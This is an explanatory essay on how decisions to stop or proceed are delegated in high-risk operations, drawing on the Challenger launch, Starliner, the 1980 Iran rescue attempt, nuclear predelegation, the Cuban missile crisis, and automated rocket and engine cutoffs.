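The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA the night before not to launch in the cold, and then changed its advice. President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate. Its report, published that June, described both the faulty joint and the decision to fly with it.

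Each booster came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. At ignition the pressure bent the metal and opened a small gap, which the rings had to fill within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and fills the gap more slowly. After a launch in January 1985, when the rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), engineers found black soot between the two rings of some joints, which meant gas had got past the first. That July one of Thiokol's engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could cost lives. The company set up a team to improve the seals, but its members complained that they could not get the help they needed.

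The forecast on 27 January was for a night well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers expected the rings to be about 29°F at launch, 24 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. That evening more than thirty people joined a telephone conference between Thiokol in Utah, the launch site in Florida, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, presented the company's recommendation not to launch until the rings were 53°F or warmer.

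Marshall's managers objected. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, pointed out that gas had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, so the link with cold was unproven. He also thought it wrong to introduce a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not go against the contractor's advice.

Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, again argued for waiting. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Mason, Lund, Joseph Kilminster and a fourth manager then made the decision without the engineers. Kilminster went back on the line and said that the cold was a concern but the evidence was inconclusive, and that Thiokol now recommended launching. No engineer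 objected on the call. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, by his own account refused to sign the recommendation, so Kilminster signed it in Utah.

Lund and Boisjoly both told the commission that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had to show that the boosters were ready to fly. That night, they felt they had to prove that the boosters would fail. The evidence could not prove either, so the burden of proof determined the decision. When the evidence is unclear, a team that has to prove danger will go ahead with a launch it would have stopped if it had to prove safety.

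The evidence was also better than anyone on the call realised. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission also counted the flights without damage, and found that three of the twenty launches at 66°F or above had shown heat damage to the rings, compared with all four at 63°F or below. Four flights is a small sample, and none was close to 29°F, but the records already existed on 27 January, so the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. Waiting would also have lost little, because the weather was due to warm up and the shuttle could fly on another day. In the earlier formula, an option to wait with a 5 per cent chance of losing the opportunity raises the required probability of a sound launch from 0.75 to above 0.98.

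### What the launch officials did not know

NASA's rules required Thiokol to report problems to Marshall, which would pass them to the shuttle programme's manager in Houston, Arnold Aldrich, and then to Jesse Moore at headquarters, who had the formal authority to launch. Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich late that night. They discussed ice on the pad and the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings. Early the next morning they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had resolved it.

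Moore, Aldrich and the launch director in Florida therefore did not know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. They also did not know that Mulloy had formally listed the joint as an obstacle to launch the previous summer and had waived the restriction for every flight since. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had told them that it could not be sure the ice was safe, but the commission found that they had not clearly understood this as an objection. The commission concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

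Moore had formal authority and Mulloy had much of the real authority. But Hardy had said that Marshall would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the four managers in Utah could have stopped the flight by standing by their first recommendation. The commission found that they had changed it to please a major customer. The officials in the next morning's launch poll could not correct this, because they had received the managers' conclusion without the disagreement behind it.

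Reinartz said he had no duty to report the matter because Marshall had settled it at its own level and had broken no launch rule. A common weakness of reporting only unresolved problems is that the person who decides a problem is resolved also decides whether his superior hears about it. Here the superior needed to know that the contractor had changed its mind within half an hour without new data.

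### Vaughan's account

The commission had described managers who responded to pressure and kept bad news from their superiors. After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, and had come to accept the danger by following them.

The O-rings were not supposed to suffer any damage. When damage first appeared, engineers at Thiokol and Marshall studied it, calculated that the rings still had a margin of safety, and recommended flying. The next flight came back safely, which seemed to confirm the calculation. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The engineers who objected in January 1986 had taken part in these judgements.

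A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle's twenty-fifth mission. Even if every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the first 24 would all have been safe about 38 per cent of the time.

Vaughan also saw the telephone conference differently. On her account, Marshall's managers were applying their normal standard of argument to a recommendation not to fly. Marshall habitually challenged contractors' arguments, and NASA's engineers expected numbers. Thiokol was proposing a limit that contradicted its own earlier advice to fly, and its charts did not show a clear relation between temperature and damage. The commission thought the standard itself was at fault, at least when applied to a recommendation not to fly.

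The two accounts lead to different remedies. If officials at the top lacked the facts, as the commission believed, a direct route for objections would have helped. If almost everyone close to the joint had come to regard the damage as normal, as Vaughan argued, Moore might have heard about the argument and still deferred to the specialists who said it was safe. The commission's findings give Vaughan some support. It concluded that a briefing at headquarters in August 1985 had described the history of O-ring damage in enough detail to require action before the next flight. But the contractor's written recommendation not to launch came later, on 27 January, and was unusual enough that Moore would have had good reason to stop and ask why, even if he had accepted the earlier damage.

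### Bringing Starliner back empty, 2024

Boeing's Starliner carried two astronauts, Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024, on its first flight with a crew. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its small steering thrusters failed as it approached the station. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. The mission was supposed to last little more than a week, but NASA spent the summer deciding whether the spacecraft could safely bring the astronauts home.

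Boeing believed it could. Engineers fired a similar thruster on the ground and found that heat could make a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but they could not predict well enough how the thrusters in orbit would behave. On 24 August NASA announced that Starliner would return empty. It landed safely in New Mexico two weeks later, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

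The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was wrong. Since another spacecraft could bring the crew home, putting them on Starliner would have gained a few months and some credit for the programme, and risked two lives. If the loss was a hundred times the gain, NASA needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a safe return before putting them on board, and the tests had not given it that much confidence.

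The officials who made this decision knew about the disagreement, unlike Moore in 1986. They also had about eleven weeks, ground tests, and their own engineers, who could question Boeing's analysis. Those who wanted to put the crew on board still had to prove their case.

NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, nevertheless classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, although nobody had been hurt. The investigators blamed hardware failures, inadequate testing before the flight, mistakes by leaders and a breakdown in working culture. NASA had supervised Boeing lightly and so knew too little about the spacecraft. Its wish to have a second company able to carry crews had influenced technical decisions, and arguments over how to bring the astronauts home had become unprofessional. The findings therefore support the decision to return Starliner empty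 much more than the decision to launch it with a crew. NASA had formal authority over both decisions, but for the launch it had depended heavily on what Boeing knew, and it learned much of what it needed to know about the thrusters only after they had failed with a crew on board.

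## Limits and permissions set before the operation

NASA had eleven weeks to decide how to bring the Starliner crew home, but a raiding party deep in a hostile country may have only minutes and may be unable to contact its superiors. A principal who expects this can settle part of the question beforehand by setting a limit, such as a wind speed above which nobody may launch, or by giving a permission, such as authority to fire after an attack without further orders.

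She might do this because a later order would arrive too late or not at all. She might also expect biased advice on the day, as when a crew that has come most of the way wants to finish. And she may not trust her own judgment then, in which case a rule she wrote calmly beforehand gives her some protection against the hope and embarrassment she will feel once the operation starts to fail.

### How tight a limit should be

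Suppose a pilot has to wait at a desert landing strip for others to arrive, and nobody can reach him there. The right length of wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 minutes. He will know the right length at the time, but he hates leaving people behind and would always stay 20 minutes too long. If the principal lets him choose freely, his typical error, measured as before, is 20 minutes. If she orders him to wait exactly 30 minutes, the error is 17.3 minutes. She does best by letting him choose but telling him to leave after 40 minutes at the latest, which reduces the error to 14.9 minutes.

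As in the earlier timing example, the best limit is the midpoint of the range it affects. Here that range is 20 to 60 minutes, so the best limit is 40 minutes. The more he is inclined to overstay, the earlier the limit should be.

| How long he would overstay | Latest departure she should set | Typical error with a free hand | Typical error if she fixes 30 minutes | Typical error with the limit |
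|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 10 | 17.3 | 8.8 |
| 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 | 17.3 | 14.9 |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

Bengt Holmström showed in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) that a principal who cannot pay for good decisions only needs to consider lists of permitted choices. For any fixed rule that turns the subordinate's reports into decisions, there is a list that gives the same result when he picks from it himself. In 1991, Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano worked out the best list for a family of simple cases and found that it sometimes has a gap, so that the subordinate may choose something low or high but nothing in between. Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek, in *Optimal Delegation* (2008), gave general conditions under which one unbroken range is best. These conditions hold when the principal's and subordinate's aims are close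 enough.

All of this assumes that the principal knows what might happen and how likely it is. Suppose a dust storm that she never thought of makes 90 minutes the right wait. A pilot who obeys the 40-minute limit leaves 50 minutes too soon, while a pilot with no limit would leave 20 minutes too late. The limit reduces the squared error by 178 on an ordinary day and increases it by 2,100 on the day of the storm, so it is worth having only if the chance of such a surprise is below about 8 per cent. She can write exceptions into the order, but only for events she has thought of.

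A go/no-go decision has only two options, so a list that omits one gives the subordinate nothing to decide. The limit then has to depend on a fact everyone can check, such as the wind speed or the number of aircraft still working. In April 1980, an American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran ended because it no longer had the minimum number of working aircraft.

### The plan for Operation Eagle Claw

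In November 1979 a group of Iranians seized the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. American officers began to plan a rescue within days, and President Jimmy Carter approved their plan on 16 April 1980. As *Disaster at Desert One* (Valliere, 1992) describes it, eight Navy helicopters would fly by night from the carrier *Nimitz* to a strip of desert codenamed Desert One, where C-130 transport aeroplanes would be waiting with fuel and the rescue force. The helicopters would refuel, carry the troops to a hiding place near Tehran and stay there all day. On the second night the troops would drive into the city in trucks and storm the embassy, and the helicopters would take the troops and hostages to an abandoned airfield, where larger aeroplanes would collect them.

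Six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway later reviewed what had gone wrong. Their findings, published as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), are the fullest official account. The officers judged the plan feasible and the decision to launch it justified, and they noted that they were writing with hindsight.

The planners raised their estimate of the helicopters they needed from four to six, then seven and finally eight, because the ground force grew and the coming warm weather would reduce how much each helicopter could lift. By mid-January they had settled on minimums of eight helicopters on the carrier, seven at take-off, six leaving Desert One and five at the hiding place, so that each stage could lose one. In the spring they confirmed that they would abort the mission if fewer than six helicopters were working at Desert One.

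The sixth helicopter mattered because the group could lose one and still have five. If each helicopter had a 95 per cent chance of getting through the next stage, a group of six would still have at least five afterwards about 97 per cent of the time, compared with only 77 per cent for a group of five.

The limit itself therefore made sense, but eight helicopters left little room above it. Statistics from 18 months of Navy flying had seemed to support that number. Holloway's group thought that a planner free of other worries would have asked for at least ten and perhaps twelve, and that the *Nimitz* could have carried several more. The planners had kept the force small for secrecy. Suppose each helicopter had an 80 per cent chance of reaching Desert One in working order. With eight, the chance of having six there would be about 80 per cent, and with eleven it would be almost 99 per cent. (This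 treats each failure as a separate piece of bad luck. A dust storm can affect every helicopter at once, so the true gain from three more would have been smaller.)

### The flight to Desert One

The helicopters took off at about 7.30 p.m. on 24 April for a flight of nearly 600 nautical miles. Two hours later the crew of Helicopter 6 saw a warning that a rotor blade might be losing pressure, which can mean the blade has cracked. They landed, confirmed the reading and abandoned the aircraft, and Helicopter 8 picked them up.

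The crew was also following a fixed limit, since a confirmed blade warning meant an automatic abort. The limit was probably stricter than necessary. The Navy had inspected 210 blades from this type of helicopter, 43 of them after such a warning, and had never found a crack. The Air Force let crews of similar helicopters fly for up to five hours after a warning if they kept their speed down, which would have been enough to reach Desert One, though perhaps not to finish the mission. One of these warnings had already ended a training flight, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers thought the crew could have made a better-informed decision if somebody had looked into the warnings before the operation.

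About an hour later the formation flew into a cloud of fine suspended dust and then, after a clear interval, into a second, thicker one. Pilots compared it to being "inside a bowl of dark milk", according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* (1980). They were navigating by sight with night-vision goggles and soon lost one another.

The flight leader, Lieutenant Colonel Edward Seiffert, turned back out of the first cloud and landed, and one other helicopter followed him. On a radio that an enemy was unlikely to overhear, Seiffert called the task force commander, Major General James Vaught, in Egypt. Vaught asked whether the mission could go on. Seiffert thought it could, and Vaught told him to continue. The other crews could not hear this conversation. Seiffert heard nothing from them and assumed they were all still on their way.

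In the second cloud, the crew of Helicopter 5 lost the instrument that showed their heading, and other flight instruments began to fail. They went down to about 75 feet and still could not see the ground. A range of mountains lay less than half an hour ahead. They turned back and reached the *Nimitz* with a few minutes' fuel left.

Six helicopters arrived at Desert One, between 50 and 85 minutes late. One of them, Helicopter 2, had lost part of its hydraulic system earlier in the night. Its crew had carried on in the hope of repairing it, but they found a burnt-out pump and had no spare. Even with a spare, they could not have finished the repair and reached the hiding place before daylight, so only five helicopters were able to continue.

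### What the pilot of Helicopter 5 knew

The pilot of Helicopter 5 turned back without knowing that the dust would end about 50 nautical miles short of Desert One or that the sky there was clear. The review group's report puts the edge of the dust a few minutes ahead of him in one section and 25 minutes ahead in another. He later told the reviewers that he would have continued if he had known, though the report describes him as certain of this in one section and as thinking it only probable in another. If he had arrived safely, there would have been six working helicopters.

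Other people in the force had the information. The C-130s had already flown to Desert One, and Valliere thinks that a simple radio call from them would have kept Helicopter 5 going. Nobody made the call, because the planners had ordered almost complete radio silence. The crews had learned to treat silence as a sign that all was well.

Secrecy was therefore the main reason the pilot did not know the weather at Desert One, but he could still have found out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers noted that he "was not told—nor did he ask" about it. They also found that the force had ways to send him the information with little risk that the Iranians would notice. Vaught and Seiffert had used such a link that night.

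Secrecy had also kept the crews from learning about the dust before they left. The task force's forecasters had a table showing how often suspended dust occurred in each part of Iran, by month. They were not allowed to meet the pilots, so an intelligence officer passed on the weather briefings and the pilots could not ask the forecasters questions. Holloway's group found that neither the helicopter pilots nor the C-130 pilots knew about the dust, but Valliere writes that the C-130 pilots did. The Department of Defense told Congress that nobody could have forecast the dust that night. This may well be right, but a pilot who knew that such clouds were common could have asked how far one usually stretched.

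The pilot's statement that he would have gone on deserves some caution, because he made it knowing how the mission had ended. Clear air at Desert One would not have restored his heading, and he still had the mountains to cross. Colonel James Kyle, who commanded at Desert One, judged the pilots more harshly in a book published ten years later, listing their questionable decisions to abort among the five main reasons for the failure.

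The pilot of Helicopter 5 also didn't know how many other helicopters could still carry out the mission. Helicopter 6 was already out, and the crew of Helicopter 2 had known for about two hours that their hydraulics were failing. When Helicopter 5 turned back, only five of the others were still sound, so the mission needed his to meet the minimum of six. He had no way of finding this out. A minimum can guide people whose decisions might reduce the number of available aircraft only if someone tells them the current number.

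### The abort recommendation

The decision to abort started with the co-pilot of Helicopter 2, who walked over to Seiffert's helicopter and reported the state of his own. Seiffert agreed that it could not fly on. Seiffert, Kyle and Colonel Charlie Beckwith, who led the ground troops, then confirmed what they had agreed during planning, that the mission needed at least six helicopters. Kyle's party radioed Vaught, who asked them to confirm that they could not go on with five. They confirmed it, Vaught told Washington, and Carter agreed.

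The official accounts describe Vaught's message to Washington differently. The Department of Defense told Congress that he sent a "recommendation" to abort, which would make the decision Carter's. The State Department's *After Action Report* says he reported his "intention" to abort, which would mean that Vaught made the decision and Carter chose not to stop him. The State Department's version repeats the chronology of Holloway's group almost word for word, so it is not an independent account.

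Carter had the formal authority but very little of the real authority. He could not judge from the White House whether a hydraulic pump would hold or how many men five helicopters could lift. At the last planning meeting, according to Valliere, Carter's national security adviser asked how they could talk to the commander during the raid. Carter replied that they would not, and promised Vaught that he would neither second-guess him nor interfere.

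The worst losses came after the decision to abort. One of the helicopters needed more fuel to get back to the *Nimitz*, and another had to move out of its way. The second helicopter rose into its own dust, drifted sideways and struck a loaded C-130. Both aircraft caught fire and eight men died. The survivors left in the remaining C-130s and abandoned the helicopters. Aborting in a desert at night is itself a dangerous operation, and the force had never rehearsed the whole of this one. The simplest form of the threshold formula omits that danger because it treats holding as harmless.

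### Whether the fixed limit helped

The limit of six worked as intended. Tired men, working amid engine noise with daylight approaching, only had to count to decide whether to go on. Without the limit, Beckwith and Seiffert would have had to work out on the spot which troops or equipment to leave behind, after five months of preparation and with strong reasons to talk themselves into continuing. The landing figures for airliners suggested that crews tend to abort too late, and agreeing on a number beforehand is a good way to guard against that.

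The limit may still have stopped a raid that would have succeeded with five helicopters. But it did not cover delays, and by then the force was up to 85 minutes behind schedule. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers thought the delay alone could have justified aborting. They wrote that even with six working helicopters, the late start might have led to something worse than an abort. With six, a force that followed the limit exactly would have flown on towards Tehran with too little darkness left.

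The plan also had a weather limit. Crews were to abort both the flight and the mission if they could not safely fly by sight. But nobody had defined how bad the visibility had to be or tested the limit. When the dust came, Seiffert thought he could continue, and Vaught accepted his judgement. Unlike the limit on numbers, which ended the mission within minutes, the weather limit had no effect, because it left the eager people on the spot to decide whether they had reached it.

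A minimum visibility might have served the mission better than a minimum number of helicopters. Under that rule, Seiffert would have turned everyone back at the first cloud, with seven helicopters still flying, and the force could have tried again within the next few days. But Helicopter 6 was already lying in the Iranian desert, and somebody might have found it before then. Holloway's group wanted firm limits for both weather and lateness, but accepted that very strict ones could have discouraged the determination such a mission needs.

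### Permission to use nuclear weapons

A limit defines when people must stop. With predelegation, the principal tells them in advance when they may act without asking. The best-known examples concern nuclear weapons, where an attack might kill or cut off the only people authorized to order a response.

Let q be the chance that a response is needed while the local commander is out of contact, and N the cost of making no response. Let m be the chance that he wrongly concludes that the conditions for acting have arisen, and M the cost of his acting on that mistake. Permission is worth giving if

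qN > mM

Whether to give permission in advance depends heavily on the weapon. Consider a commander who has nuclear-armed missiles to shoot down bombers on their way to a city. Suppose that in any year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance (q) that bombers come while he cannot reach the President, and that letting them through would do 10,000 units of harm (N). Suppose too that there is a 1-in-100 chance (m) that he fires by mistake, which would do 100 units of harm (M). Then qN is 10 and mM is 1, so he should have permission. Now consider a submarine captain with a nuclear torpedo. He may have a 1-in-10 chance of coming under attack while out of contact, but holding fire would lose one submarine, which is 1 unit of harm. If a mistaken shot could start a nuclear war, which would do 10,000 units of harm, then even a 1-in-100 chance of a mistake makes mM 100, against 0.1 for qN, so he should not have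 permission. These figures are invented, but no plausible change to them would reverse the second result.

President Dwight Eisenhower's advance permissions to use nuclear weapons followed roughly this order. In 1956 he authorised commanders to use them in the air defence of the United States. In 1957 he approved a wider permission, but his officials did not agree on the detailed instructions until 1959. When there was clearly no time for the President or his successor to decide, the wider permission let senior commanders use nuclear weapons against an attack on the country or on major American forces abroad, and retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. Eisenhower worried about mistakes and kept this permission very secret.

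John F. Kennedy's advisers disliked the arrangements they inherited. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a commander facing a large Soviet attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if a fault at either end of the line kept him from reaching the President.

Bundy had found a weakness in any permission that depends on lost contact. Contact may be lost because the enemy has destroyed the capital or because a telephone exchange has broken down. On 24 November 1961 the headquarters of the American bomber force lost its lines to the early-warning radars and to the air-defence command at the same moment, which looked like the start of an attack. Bomber crews prepared to take off. The cause was an overheated motor at one relay station in Colorado, through which all the supposedly separate lines ran. Such faults raise both q and m in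 the expression, because they cut a commander off and also make him more likely to think that war has begun.

Permissions also go out of date. According to declassified notes of a White House meeting, by October 1968 the standing instructions provided for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the President was dead or missing after an attack. This applied even if only one of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional. The two countries had been openly hostile to each other for years by then, yet a commander who followed the instructions exactly could have killed millions of people in a country that had not attacked. President Lyndon Johnson approved a change that allowed a reply against one country alone and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

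### Always and never

Governments want nuclear weapons to always work when the proper person orders their use and never to go off otherwise. Most measures that serve one aim harm the other. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, called this the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). A crew that can fire without outside help can retaliate after losing contact, but it can also fire by mistake or in defiance of its orders.

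A crew under a written order may still be physically able to fire without permission. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for the American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. A crew cannot use a locked weapon until it receives a code from its superiors, which greatly reduces the chance of an unauthorized launch. But a crew cut off from its superiors cannot fire even when it should, so a government that wants its weapons to be usable whenever they are needed has to give the codes to more people or protect its communications better.

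### Changing Soviet orders in Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began sending missiles to Cuba, along with more than 40,000 troops to protect them. The force had the long-range missiles that caused the crisis, and also nearly a hundred smaller nuclear warheads for use against an invasion fleet or a landing. As far as anyone knows, none of the smaller warheads had coded locks. The commander, General Issa Pliyev, was 6,000 miles from Moscow, and an American invasion would probably have cut his communications in its first hours.

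Pliyev's permission to use nuclear weapons changed several times. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped to plan the deployment, disclosed in 1992 that Pliyev had held authority to use short-range nuclear rockets. By later accounts, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave him this authority orally in July, for use if the Americans invaded and Pliyev could not reach Moscow. In September the General Staff drafted a written order granting the same authority, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. On 22 October, a few hours before Kennedy announced that he knew about the missiles, Moscow told Pliyev to resist an invasion with everything except the nuclear weapons. On 27 October Malinovsky repeated the ban and named each type of weapon it covered.

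Pliyev therefore had the most freedom in July, when an invasion was unlikely, and none in late October, when he was most likely to need it. The change is easier to understand given that a mistake was more likely and more dangerous during the crisis, with American aircraft overhead every day, than in the summer. Permission for Pliyev also could not deter the Americans, because they did not know about it. American planners prepared an invasion without knowing that the smaller warheads were on the island.

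The ban did not make the force safe. On the morning of 27 October an American U-2 spy plane crossed Cuba, and the air-defence officers on duty feared that it had photographed their positions. When they could not reach Pliyev, two generals below him gave the order to fire, by most accounts without authority, and a missile killed the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Moscow reacted mildly, and Malinovsky told the generals that they had been too hasty. Kennedy's advisers took the shot for a deliberate escalation by Moscow, and several wanted to bomb the missile site in reply.

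### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba at the beginning of October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo alongside conventional ones. Their officers later disagreed about their orders. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the boats, recalled a senior officer telling the captains just before they left that they could use the nuclear torpedo if Moscow ordered it or if an attack made a hole in the hull. Others remembered that they needed an order from Moscow in every case. Svetlana Savranskaya, who collected these recollections in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005), found no written order that would settle the question. As with Hentsch on the Marne, the exact terms of the permission depended on what people remembered of a conversation.

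On 27 October American destroyers trapped one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Its batteries were almost flat, parts of the boat were well above 40°C, and it had been out of touch with Moscow for some time. The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board. He said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have broken out and ordered his men to make the nuclear torpedo ready. In Orlov's account, the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was also on board, then talked to Savitsky, who calmed down and decided to surface.

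Others who served in the brigade doubted this story, and Arkhipov himself told a different one in 1997. In his account, the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when an American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights on and guns firing. A captain on the bridge, blinded and deafened, could easily have believed he was under attack, dived at once, and then used his weapons. The historian Serhii Plokhy gives a similar account in *Nuclear Folly* (2021). Savitsky orders a dive and has the torpedo tubes prepared, but Arkhipov, still on the bridge, sees the nearest destroyer signalling an apology and stops him.

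The evidence is weak for a formal rule that three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire, although popular accounts often describe one and say that Arkhipov alone refused. If Moscow's order was necessary in every case, the officers on board had no right to fire even if they all agreed, and Arkhipov was giving advice. He outranked nobody in the boat's formal command, but he was the captain's equal in rank and had a high reputation in the fleet. Nor would three consents have been three independent checks, because all three men had heard the same explosions and breathed the same air. In Plokhy's version, Arkhipov was most useful because he stood where he could see something that Savitsky could not.

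A few days earlier, the Americans had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by sending Moscow a description of the practice charges and what they meant. The submarines' officers later said that nobody had passed it on to them.

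## Automatic systems that can stop or fire

A machine can apply a preset limit or permission faster than any crew, and it doesn't get tired or frightened. But it also applies the rule when a sensor is wrong or when something happens that its designers didn't plan for. The four systems in this section use rules that engineers wrote by hand, not learned models, so it is fairly clear what each system measured and what it should have done.

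### Destroying a rocket that strays

A rocket that veers off course can threaten a town within seconds, so American launch ranges require every rocket to carry a means of destroying itself. For decades a range safety officer gave the destruct command. The officer tracked the rocket by telemetry, radar and cameras and sent the command through special antennas, according to Defense Daily's *Air Force Eyes Autonomous Flight Safety For All Space Launches*. When an Antares rocket failed moments after leaving its pad in Virginia in October 2014, the officer triggered the destruct system before the rocket hit the ground, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Space Force Looks to Range of the Future 2028 Initiative*.

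Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* reported that a SpaceX Falcon 9 launched on 19 February 2017 was the first rocket the US Air Force launched with a fully automatic system for destroying it in flight. A computer on the rocket works out its position from GPS data and checks its path against rules that engineers load before launch. One common rule is to destroy the rocket if the point where its wreckage would land crosses a line on the map. Under another, if navigation data is lost, the computer counts down the time before the rocket could reach anyone and then destroys it.

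Faster reactions allow the lines to be closer to a town without putting it at more risk. Suppose the predicted landing point is moving towards the town at one kilometre a second, and an officer needs three seconds to see the problem, decide and send the command. The officer's line has to be three kilometres further from the town than the line for a system that reacts at once. The officer would therefore destroy some rockets that would have recovered before reaching the system's line.

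Once a rocket with the fully automatic system has left the pad, nobody on the ground can overrule the computer. People use their judgement beforehand, when they write and approve the rules. If the rules overlook something, no officer can correct for it during the flight, but in most failures an officer would have had only a few seconds to think of it.

Officials have justified the change mainly as a way to save money and launch more often. In *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, Herman cited ageing equipment and fewer staff. *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that by 2022 the range at Cape Canaveral no longer needed about a dozen facilities for each launch that used the system. Neither source shows that the computer makes fewer mistakes than an officer, and rockets go off course too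 rarely for a good comparison.

Defense Daily reported that a November 2019 memorandum gave companies using the two main military ranges, in Florida and California, until 1 October 2025 to switch to automatic systems. At that time, United Launch Alliance's older Atlas and Delta rockets had no such system. The deadline has passed, and Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System*, a list of documents for launch companies, still states the requirement.

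A correct decision can also fail in execution. In April 2023 the first full-size Starship rocket went out of control, and its automatic system fired the destruct charges, but the rocket held together for about 40 seconds more. An officer's command would have fired the same charges with the same result. SpaceX later strengthened the charges.

### Challenger's engines, July 1985

Six months before its last flight, the shuttle *Challenger* had two automatic engine shutdowns in the same month. In the first, on 12 July 1985, a coolant valve on one main engine closed too slowly, and all three engines shut down three seconds before the planned lift-off. Stopping was easy at that point because the crew were still on the ground and the solid boosters, which cannot be shut down once lit, had not yet ignited. The shuttle launched 17 days later.

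The second shutdown happened in flight. A turbine-driven pump fed hydrogen fuel to each engine, and two sensors measured the temperature of the gas leaving the turbine. If the temperature passed a fixed limit, the engine's computer shut the engine down, because an overheating pump could break apart before anyone reacted. Normally both sensors had to read above the limit, but if the computer had already rejected one as faulty, the other was enough.

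According to NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985), one of the sensors on engine 1 began to fail two minutes after lift-off, and its reading started to drift. At 3 minutes 41 seconds the other sensor apparently failed as well. The first sensor's reading kept drifting until it passed the limit at 5 minutes 43 seconds, and the engine shut down. Every other reading from the engine looked satisfactory.

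At 8 minutes 13 seconds, a sensor on engine 3 also passed the limit. The engine's second sensor was still within its limits, but close to the top of them, according to Spacefacts' *Human Orbital Spaceflights*. Spacefacts credits Jenny Howard, the engineer watching the engines from mission control, with quickly telling the crew to switch off automatic shutdown for the two remaining engines. About three seconds after the first sensor passed the limit, its reading became physically implausible. The computer could then have rejected it, which would have left engine 3 with a single sensor of the same type. Both engines ran until their normal cutoff, about a minute and a half later.

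Howard's decision makes sense once stopping has a cost of its own. Let p be the chance that the engine is sound and the sensor wrong. G and L are the gain from keeping a sound engine running and the loss from keeping a failing one running, as before, and S is the harm done by shutting the engine down. Keeping it running is better when

p > (L − S) / (L + G)

With G = 100 and L = 300, the threshold is 0.75 if stopping does no harm, as on the pad. It is 0.70 if S is 20, because the shuttle will only reach a lower orbit, and 0.25 if S is 200, because a second shutdown might keep the shuttle from reaching orbit. These figures are invented, but the order of the thresholds is right. The temperature limit was the same each time, although the harm from a mistaken shutdown had grown.

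She also had better evidence than the engine's computer. The first shutdown had given the controllers two and a half minutes to consider whether the sensors were at fault, and they could compare the temperature readings with the engine's other data.

Two sensors on each engine gave less protection than it seemed, because their errors were probably not independent. Three of the six sensors of this kind failed or drifted on one flight. The Los Angeles Times article *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month* traced the fault to a heating step in manufacturing, at 1,970°F, that weakened a wire inside the sensors. The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, lowered the temperature to 1,800°F for the replacements. Adding more of the old sensors would have helped much less than adding some of a different make.

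Switching off the shutdowns was still risky, because the automatic system would not have protected the crew if a pump had really overheated in the last minute and a half. As it was, *Challenger* reached a lower orbit than planned, raised it later, and stayed up a day longer than scheduled.

### Two orders over Lake Constance, July 2002

The controllers in Houston could switch off the automatic system they disagreed with, but an air traffic controller in Zurich late on 1 July 2002 didn't know that an automatic system was giving orders. A Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minutes before the collision.

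Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. It gets the position and altitude of nearby aircraft from their transponders, and every second it recalculates the time until each one will be at its closest. At high altitude, it alerts the crew to other traffic 48 seconds before that point, and at 35 seconds it issues an instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre.

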